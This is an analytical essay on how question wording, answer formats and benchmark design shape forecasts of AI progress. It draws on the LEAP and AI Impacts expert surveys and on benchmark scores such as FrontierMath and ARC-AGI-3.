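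Election forecasts also use both shares and probabilities. If a candidate's expected vote share in a two-way race is 52%, and the forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) reports that voters who see a probability of winning judge the closeness of the race differently from those who see a vote share. The mistake with LEAP was the reverse, reading a share as a probability.

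A forecaster's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that only 10% will. The best answer is the mean, 34%, if the penalty is the square of the error, but the median, 10%, if the penalty is the size of the error. LEAP referred respondents to a separate page of instructions for the scoring methods it might use. Few respondents are likely to have worked out how the scoring rule affected their best answer during a survey that took a median of 44 minutes.

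After critics raised the problem, the researchers corrected the report in late 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction fixed the description of the question, but it couldn't establish which question the respondents had thought they were answering. At least one of them, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

The researchers asked about the panel partly because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a survey will produce a number that LEAP can use to score the forecasts. They also argued that a stubborn expert who would call any outcome rapid can still give a useful forecast of what other experts will say. Both are fair reasons to ask about the panel, but experts should also give their own probabilities, because the panel question alone doesn't distinguish Ben from Carla.

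When the institute reused the scenarios in a later survey of economists and other groups, it told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. It also showed them the earlier panel's averages, which may have pulled their answers towards those figures. For LEAP's spring 2026 question about general AI, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents did give a probability, but it was the probability that more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Their answers are therefore also forecasts of what judges will say.

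### One average, several questions

The bet and the survey were vague in different places. The bet's rule for combining the parts of a picture, "correct in every particular," was clear, because one missing part was enough to fail. But it was unclear what counted as getting a part right, such as how red a basketball has to be. LEAP's scenarios are more than two pages long and describe each ability fairly concretely, but respondents had to decide for themselves how to combine the abilities. More detail wouldn't have helped much with that, and might have made it harder by giving them more to weigh.

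In both cases people chose their own threshold. Suppose half the forecasters read a milestone loosely and give it a 70% chance, while the other half read it strictly and give it 10%. The average is 40%, which nobody forecast. Adding more forecasters won't fix this, because the average will still depend on how many people read the question each way.

The average can mislead even when everyone agrees about AI. Suppose every member of a panel thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% if it didn't. Those who think the survey asks for a probability will answer 10%. Those who notice that it asks for a share will answer 26%. If half the panel reads the question each way, the average is 18%, and the members appear to disagree about AI when they don't.

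Across the LEAP questions that let respondents express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of those questions are about measurable things, such as electricity use, which leave less room for different readings. On a question as open as the three scenarios, some of the apparent disagreement about the future of AI could be disagreement about what "slow" means.

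## Survey wording: tasks, occupations, years and probabilities

Two surveys may give different dates for general AI because they asked different questions or because they asked different people. Survey designers can separate these causes by randomly splitting one pool of respondents into groups and giving each group a different wording. The groups should have similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers this way in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and some changes in wording moved the forecast date by decades.

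### From three answers to one date

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used two question formats, each producing three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half of respondents estimated how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do something. The other half estimated how likely AI was to be able to do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent used the same format throughout.

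The curve they fitted to each person's answers was a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one number that sets its shape and another that sets its scale. They chose the version with the smallest squared errors at the three points, then averaged everyone's curves year by year:

F(t) = (F1(t) + F2(t) + ... + FN(t)) / N

The headline date, when F(t) reaches 50%, may not be close to any respondent's estimate. Suppose one person is sure that AI will reach a milestone within 10 years and another is sure it will take 200. Their average probability then stays at 50% for 190 years, and a small change in either answer could move the headline date by more than a century.

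A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows that one respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the average hardly changed when he used curves that match every answer exactly, and the choice of curve matters far less than the wording.

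### Every task or every occupation

Most respondents got a question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group got one about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

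| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, so small samples don't explain the gap between the forecasts. The forecasts also put FAOL after HLMI, which is the wrong order. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

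*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents to the first survey expected machines to do every task in 45 years. But those asked about occupations expected machines to take between 80 and 124 years to do the single job of AI researcher, depending on where the respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia gave 109 years for AI researchers and 104 for all occupations, which is impossible because all occupations include AI researchers. The occupation groups were small that year (97 people in all), so the exact figures are uncertain.

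### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know, but they list some possibilities, and their own data can test several of them.

Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. In 2023 the most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56, ahead of management and the arts. These answers suggest that physical work is not the main reason for later FAOL forecasts, although it is a possible explanation, since robots lag behind software and people may imagine physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Respondents who were mainly worried about robots' manual skills would have named jobs such as plumbing.

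Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when employers would actually replace people. If so, the delay should be longest for jobs with heavy regulation and nervous customers. But in 2016 respondents expected machines to match surgeons in about 31 to 46 years, decades before they expected machines to match AI researchers, whose employers would presumably adopt the machines immediately.

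Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who got the FAOL question could allow for wars and other disasters. As a rough check, Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110 and FAOL 50%. If permanent disasters explained the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of one before 2110 at 1 − 0.5/0.8, or about 38%. But by 2051 FAOL has only a 20% chance while HLMI has more than 50%, which would require a chance of disaster above 60%. Permanent disasters can't explain both gaps, because the chance that one has already happened can't fall over time. Temporary disruptions could produce this pattern, but respondents would still have to think it more likely than not that science will be in serious trouble by the middle of the century.

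A better explanation is that people think of a job as more than its tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, told their respondents that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. If AI could do *every* task, it should be able to replace the lawyer, because running a case from start to finish is a task too. But someone who reads "task" as something short and self-contained, like most of the 39 milestones, could believe that AI will do every task long before it can do a researcher's job. This fits the late date forecast for automating AI researchers, and nothing in the surveys rules it out.

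The word "occupation" alone can't push the date into the next century. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median date was 2040. The comparison is loose because they set a lower bar and surveyed different people, but they also didn't ask anyone to consider which profession would be automated last.

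A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* offers a blunter explanation, that respondents probably weren't thinking very carefully about automating all jobs. This is believable, since the survey took about 16 minutes. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and the gap has gone the same way three times. Careless respondents are more likely to rely on ideas from the preceding questions.

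### Naming the parts

Respondents in the FAOL group first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for an occupation they had named themselves as likely to be automated late, and only then for all occupations. The HLMI group did not see this list of occupations.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory in 1994 that predicts what such a list should do. According to their *support theory*, people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When people weigh A against B,

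P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting the description of an event into parts tends to raise the probability people give it, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%.

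Listing occupations lowers the probability of FAOL in any given year and makes its date later. Listing heart disease and cancer makes death from natural causes look more likely because either one is enough to cause such a death, whereas FAOL needs machines to master surgery, sales and AI research. Any one occupation that has not been automated, whether surgeon, AI researcher or the one the respondent named as last, is enough to mean that FAOL has not arrived, so the list adds support to "not yet".

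Support theory predicts the direction of the gap but may not account for its size. For 2110, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of HLMI and even for FAOL. To explain the whole gap, the list would have to make "not yet" seem four times as well supported. In the experiment on causes of death, the odds of natural causes only about doubled, from 1.4 to 2.7. Treating an average of many forecasts as one person's judgement is crude, but the comparison suggests that the list explains part of the gap and that different readings of "task" and "occupation" probably explain the rest.

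Another pair of questions suggests that these researchers' answers depend on how an event is described. In 2023, some gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

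### How much "every" is worth

Another possibility is that people read "every task" loosely, as nearly every task, but take "all occupations" literally because they have just named the last one. This difference could shift forecasts by decades. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people when AI systems would be able to do 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are paid for, and the median answers were 25 and 50 years.

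Yet the effect can disappear when different people see the different thresholds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 survey of AI researchers that used a looser definition than HLMI. Under this definition, machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey gave a date of 2060, while the same method applied to the 2016 answers about every task gave 2058, so the much easier target had a slightly later date.

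The three years between the surveys could have hidden some difference, but the simplest explanation is that researchers who see only one definition answer a general question about very capable AI and pay little attention to the percentage. Researchers who see 90% and 99% side by side do notice the difference. A forecaster who compares definitions from separate surveys therefore can't assume that respondents took the details of each definition into account.

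### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answer format also changes the date, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while for those who gave probabilities it was 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

The curves didn't create this difference, because it is already there in the median answers that Adamczewski lists:

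| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within set periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For HLMI, respondents who gave probabilities put both the 10% and the 50% chance twice as far away as those who gave years. The FAOL row has another problem, because half the respondents answered no questions about dates more than 50 years away, and their median probability at 50 years was only 10%. Their estimates of when the chance would reach 50% therefore came almost entirely from the fitted curves.

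Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Asking for years gave timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities. In their model that included both respondents' backgrounds and survey features, this difference in wording was the only factor that significantly predicted the forecast date.

Nobody has established why people forecast later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at a given probability. One possible reason is that asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it will be at some point, while a list of periods lets a doubter give each one a low probability. (AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years.) Another is that people spread their answers over whatever scale they get, so someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may start low to leave room for the probability to grow.

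It isn't clear which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. AI has since done several of the 39 tasks well before the combined forecast predicted, which favours the format that gives earlier dates. But this evidence is lopsided for now, because by 2026 a forecast of 2040 can have proved too late but not too early.

The effect of format is larger than the change that made the 2023 survey famous, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That change is still informative, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way and a constant bias would cancel out. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Trends between rounds of the same survey are therefore safer to use than the dates from any one round.

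### Which number becomes the headline

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Most readers have therefore seen the survey's forecast of 2047 for HLMI but not its forecast of 2116 for FAOL, although the two questions are similar.

His remedy is to pool the two sets of answers with equal weight and take the median forecast instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is right that authors will otherwise pick the date they like. But the pooled dates don't refer to any single event that respondents were asked about, and a reader who sees only one figure is even less likely to learn that the wording mattered. He also recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of 2073, which is better advice.

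His analysis also shows that the 2116 estimate is fragile. Forecasts of the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so their average rises very slowly over time. In his rerun of the original method, the chance of FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. A few more optimists or pessimists in the sample could have moved the 50% date by decades. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is real, but 69 years is too precise an estimate of it.

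In the 2025 journal version of the study, Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, so FAOL looks like the outlier. But the question was about single areas of AI, and an area can reach human level without every job being automated.

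A newer edition could show whether the gap remains after the recent progress in AI, but AI Impacts had not posted results from one on its blog as of October 2025.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest effect of answer format comes from outside the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested two ways of asking college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to the odds of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning.

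The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. The odds for lightning strikes suggest to respondents that the answer belongs among very rare events. A percentage box can push answers upward instead, because most people enter whole numbers, and someone who merely thinks extinction is unlikely may write 5% without meaning 1 in 20.

An effect anywhere near a factor of 750,000 isn't possible in practice for a 50% date. A probability of 50% can at most double, and it could in theory fall to one in a million, but people have a fair sense of what an even chance means. An error of five percentage points matters enormously if the true answer is one in a million, but near the middle of the HLMI curve it would move the date by three to ten years.

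The format could still seriously distort forecasts of general AI when probabilities are extreme, for example when a survey asks for the chance of AGI within a year or of a milestone that hardly anyone expects. A respondent who answers "2%" in those cases may just mean "no". Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may protect them somewhat, but that a similar effect could apply to them.

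### What LEAP's 2050 refers to

The spring 2026 LEAP survey is much more recent, and its date of 2050 looks close to AI Impacts' 2047. But the 2050 date comes with too many conditions to fit in a headline.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes its definition of AGI in two different ways in the same post. In the main text, a commercially available system has to meet the standard of a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. In a footnote, the system has to beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

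These are different targets. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. But the footnote has no cost limit, and a system could meet it by doing the vast majority of all tasks while failing badly in a few occupations, which the main text doesn't allow. The post introduces both definitions with "we defined", so it's unclear which one the panelists saw. They more likely saw the longer version, since it comes with the full question, but anyone who quotes 2050 should say which definition they mean.

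The date is also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year, assuming that it happens. The medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance by some year, one has to multiply by 0.8:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t | AGI before 2100)

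The unconditional chance is only 40% by 2050. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057 or 2058. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but dropping the condition makes the forecast look roughly seven years earlier than it is.

### Definitions and dates since 2023

| What has to happen | Who answered | Date for a 50% chance |
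|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| HLMI, asking for years | A random half of them | 2040 |
| HLMI, asking for probabilities | The other half | 2057 |
| FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL answers pooled | The same researchers, in Adamczewski's reanalysis | 2073 |
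| Most of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
| The same, without assuming that it happens | LEAP experts, calculated from the medians | About 2057 |
| The four conditions of the "general AI" question | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |

The first five dates come from one pool of researchers, so the 76-year gap between the earliest and latest is due to wording, format and analysis. The two LEAP groups answered the same question, so the three-year gap between them is due to differences in who belongs to each group.

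Forecasts from different populations can differ by more than that. In the same LEAP survey, panelists forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, respondents from Asia expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

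The two kinds of difference are hard to separate when comparing surveys. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, accepts 90% of tasks and allows a higher cost than human workers, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. Both are reasons to expect an earlier date than 2047, but the experts gave a later one. They may be more cautious than the researchers in the 2023 survey, or they may have allowed time for a majority of the panel to be convinced. They may also have given the 90% threshold as little attention as Zhang's respondents seem to have done. Finding out would require asking a random half of the LEAP panel the HLMI question.

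## Benchmark scores as milestones: saturation, thresholds and ceilings

A question about a benchmark score avoids many of the problems with surveys. Forecasters don't have to decide what "every task" means or guess how a panel will vote, because they are predicting a published number. Popular benchmarks also have a record of past scores, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. But that trend is rarely a straight line, and the date a milestone is reached depends on which score counts as success, how many answers in the answer key are wrong and what software is used with the model.

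### Why a straight line misleads

Scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Most benchmarks have a few easy questions, a lot of harder ones and a few that are extremely hard, so a given improvement in a model adds the most points in the middle of the range. A logistic curve is a simple model of this:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the date in years, m is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets how fast the score rises. With k = 2.2 per year, the score takes about a year to rise from 10% to 50% and another year to reach 90%.

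The score rises by k × s × (1 − s) a year. At 10%, that is 2.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 20 percentage points a year. A forecaster who extends this pace in a straight line expects the score to reach 90% in about four years, but the curve gets there in two. From 2%, the straight line takes about 20 years to reach 90% and the curve takes less than three. Above the halfway point, straight lines are too optimistic. At 50%, the score rises by 55 points a year, so a straight line reaches 90% in under nine months, but the curve takes a year.

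Forecasters can straighten the curve by converting scores to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which rise by k every year. But this requires reliable early scores. On a benchmark of 300 questions, the difference between three right answers and nine could be luck, but it moves every later date on this curve by about six months.

### 50%, 90% or "human level"

On the same curve, AI reaches 50% one year after it scores 10%, 90% after two years and 99% after just over three. Going from 90% to 99% takes longer than going from 50% to 90%. Asking when AI will reach 99% instead of 50% therefore moves the date back by just over two years.

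Whether a score counts as "human level" depends on which humans are used for comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions. Yet *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, states that humans can solve all of its environments. Both can be true, because the people who solve one environment may fail at another.

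FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, has the same problem. About 40 strong undergraduates and experts tried 23 of its problems in a competition at MIT. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the average score was 19%, but that together they solved 35%. On the curve above, 19% comes about four months after 10%, and 35% about nine months after 10%. A headline about AI passing human level could appear 20 months before AI reached 90%.

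### How quickly benchmarks saturate

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Claimed meaning | Saturation | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% | Broad academic and professional knowledge | About 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
| MATH | 2021 | 7% | Skill at competition mathematics | Late 2024 | Harder sets, including FrontierMath |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | 39% | Graduate-level science | Winter 2025 (96% by September 2026) | No direct one |
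| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | Expert mathematics that takes people hours or days | Close: 87% in June 2026 | Tier 4, then unsolved problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | Expert knowledge across many subjects | Not yet: 65% in September 2026 | A corrected version |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Learning unfamiliar games | September 2026 with OpenAI's adapter (99.9%); not yet with the standard software (62.7%) | In planning |

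The September 2026 scores for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the starting score for ARC-AGI-3. The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard software rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about five months. That implies a k of about 13, six times the value in the example, so even a forecaster who knew about the S-shape would probably have expected a score of 62.7% much later.

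Famous benchmarks may not be typical. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found high saturation in 29 of them. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index value of 0.7 or more counts as high. The standard error is calculated as if a test with n questions had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from distorting the results. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 73%. The index is then about 0.74, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index would be about 0.001.

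When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice by using the full number of questions, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks moved into a different category, though their order barely changed. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are, so it can be high even when those models all do badly. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

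In that comparison, benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older ones were somewhat more saturated, but the trend with age alone wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

### What forecasters got right in 2025

The AI Digest survey, which also included the question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The table adds the value of k that would produce each rise in one year on a logistic curve.

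| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 (0.8 after o3) |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.2 (0.5 after o3) |
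| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where 1 is the human experts' baseline | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. Over a hundred respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it.

However, the accuracy of the FrontierMath median was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The published median of 40% combines forecasts from before and after the announcement.

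The new baseline was o3's score as measured by OpenAI, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's own runs, in which o3 scored at most about 19%. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey's reference figures were out of date for several weeks, so some respondents were still reasoning from a score of 55%. This would have tended to make their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was still too high.

Respondents who were optimistic about SWE-bench Verified expected the score to keep climbing quickly until it neared the top. If it had risen from 71.7% with a k of 2.2, it would have reached about 96%, or 88% with a ceiling of 90%. The median forecast was also 88%, but the actual climb was much slower. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly overestimated the score. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI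 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

Many respondents expected AI companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Companies did publish high scores, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. The concern about unreported scores was still reasonable, because a question about the best reported score can only establish a lower bound on what AI can do. The RE-Bench outcome, for example, comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better if someone had tested them.

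OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, while people were forecasting scores on it, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The starting score and the final score therefore come from partly different tests.

### Reaching a 2030 forecast within weeks

The LEAP experts' forecasts were much less accurate for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

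The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commented that the set had only 15. The top four models had each solved one when the survey opened. The 14% forecast amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 later solved five.

Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. If ten such models each took a test, with independent results, there is about a 39% chance that at least one would get five or more right. The benchmark also gets new problems regularly, and the question counts the best score, so a lucky result on one set stands even if models do worse on the next.

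Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of the error. These experts are also hard to compare with the AI Digest respondents, because people who expect fast progress will look like better forecasters in a year when progress is fast. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

### When the answer key is wrong

A model that is always right can't score 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, which caps that model's score at about 93%. A model that scores 96% must then be giving some of the wrong official answers, perhaps because it has memorised them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports ambiguous questions and automatic graders that reject correct answers because of their format.

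A ceiling below the milestone score makes the milestone impossible, but a ceiling just above it also delays the milestone. On the curve with k = 2.2, rising from 10% to 90% takes two years with no ceiling below 100%, two and a half years with a ceiling of 93%, and three years with a ceiling of 91%.

FrontierMath shows that even careful developers can badly misjudge a benchmark's ceiling. When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original set.

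These errors change the meaning of an earlier result. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham found that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once in over a hundred runs. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems and for further attempts, he estimated that about 20% were beyond the models of the time. But the later review corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers. If models could never get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57%, which they had already reached collectively. The real ceiling was probably higher, since models may have solved some problems despite the faults. Even so, many of the problems that looked too hard for AI may just have had the wrong answer in the answer key.

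The correction also affected a prediction market. Before the correction, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that AI would reach 90% on the benchmark's hardest tier in 2026. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI releases an updated test of comparable difficulty, the new version counts. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September, solving all but one of the 41 private problems.

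Errors in the answer key may account for some of that surprise. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 (17 of 48 private problems) and 72.5% on the new one. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If GPT-5.5 had gained all 12 corrected problems and had solved none of the seven removed ones, its score would have risen to 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections can therefore explain nearly all of the rise, but only in this extreme case, so a different run or a larger computing allowance probably helped too.

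Humanity's Last Exam also has faulty questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight models on a corrected version, and their scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points. The current score of 65% therefore does not show that AI gets a third of the exam wrong.

### Leaked questions and changed settings

Leaks of test material into training data, by contrast, raise scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra may have seen material about the older flaws in training. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

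A developer's access to benchmark questions doesn't always help its model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the held-back problems and 18% of those OpenAI could see. This is good evidence against leakage for that model, unless the problems OpenAI could see were much harder.

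The software around a model can affect its benchmark score as much as the model itself does. The standard software for ARC-AGI-3 discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record got too long, the software deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

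GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and admits that TNW had itself published the misleading one.

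ARC Prize wants identical conditions so that it can compare models, while OpenAI wants conditions that match how people use its products. OpenAI's approach seems better for forecasting what AI can do, since the adapter uses features that any customer can switch on. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Published scores can also change. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. The answer to a question about whether the model had reached 80% would have changed twice.

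### Smooth progress that looks sudden

FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and Our World in Data (2026) notes that there is no partial credit. This can turn steady improvement into a jump. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
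|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who looked only at the final scores would see almost no change while the model's success rate per step went from 50% to 70%, and then a sudden rise.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about the "emergent" abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they showed that many of the jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit, for example by counting the correct digits in a sum.

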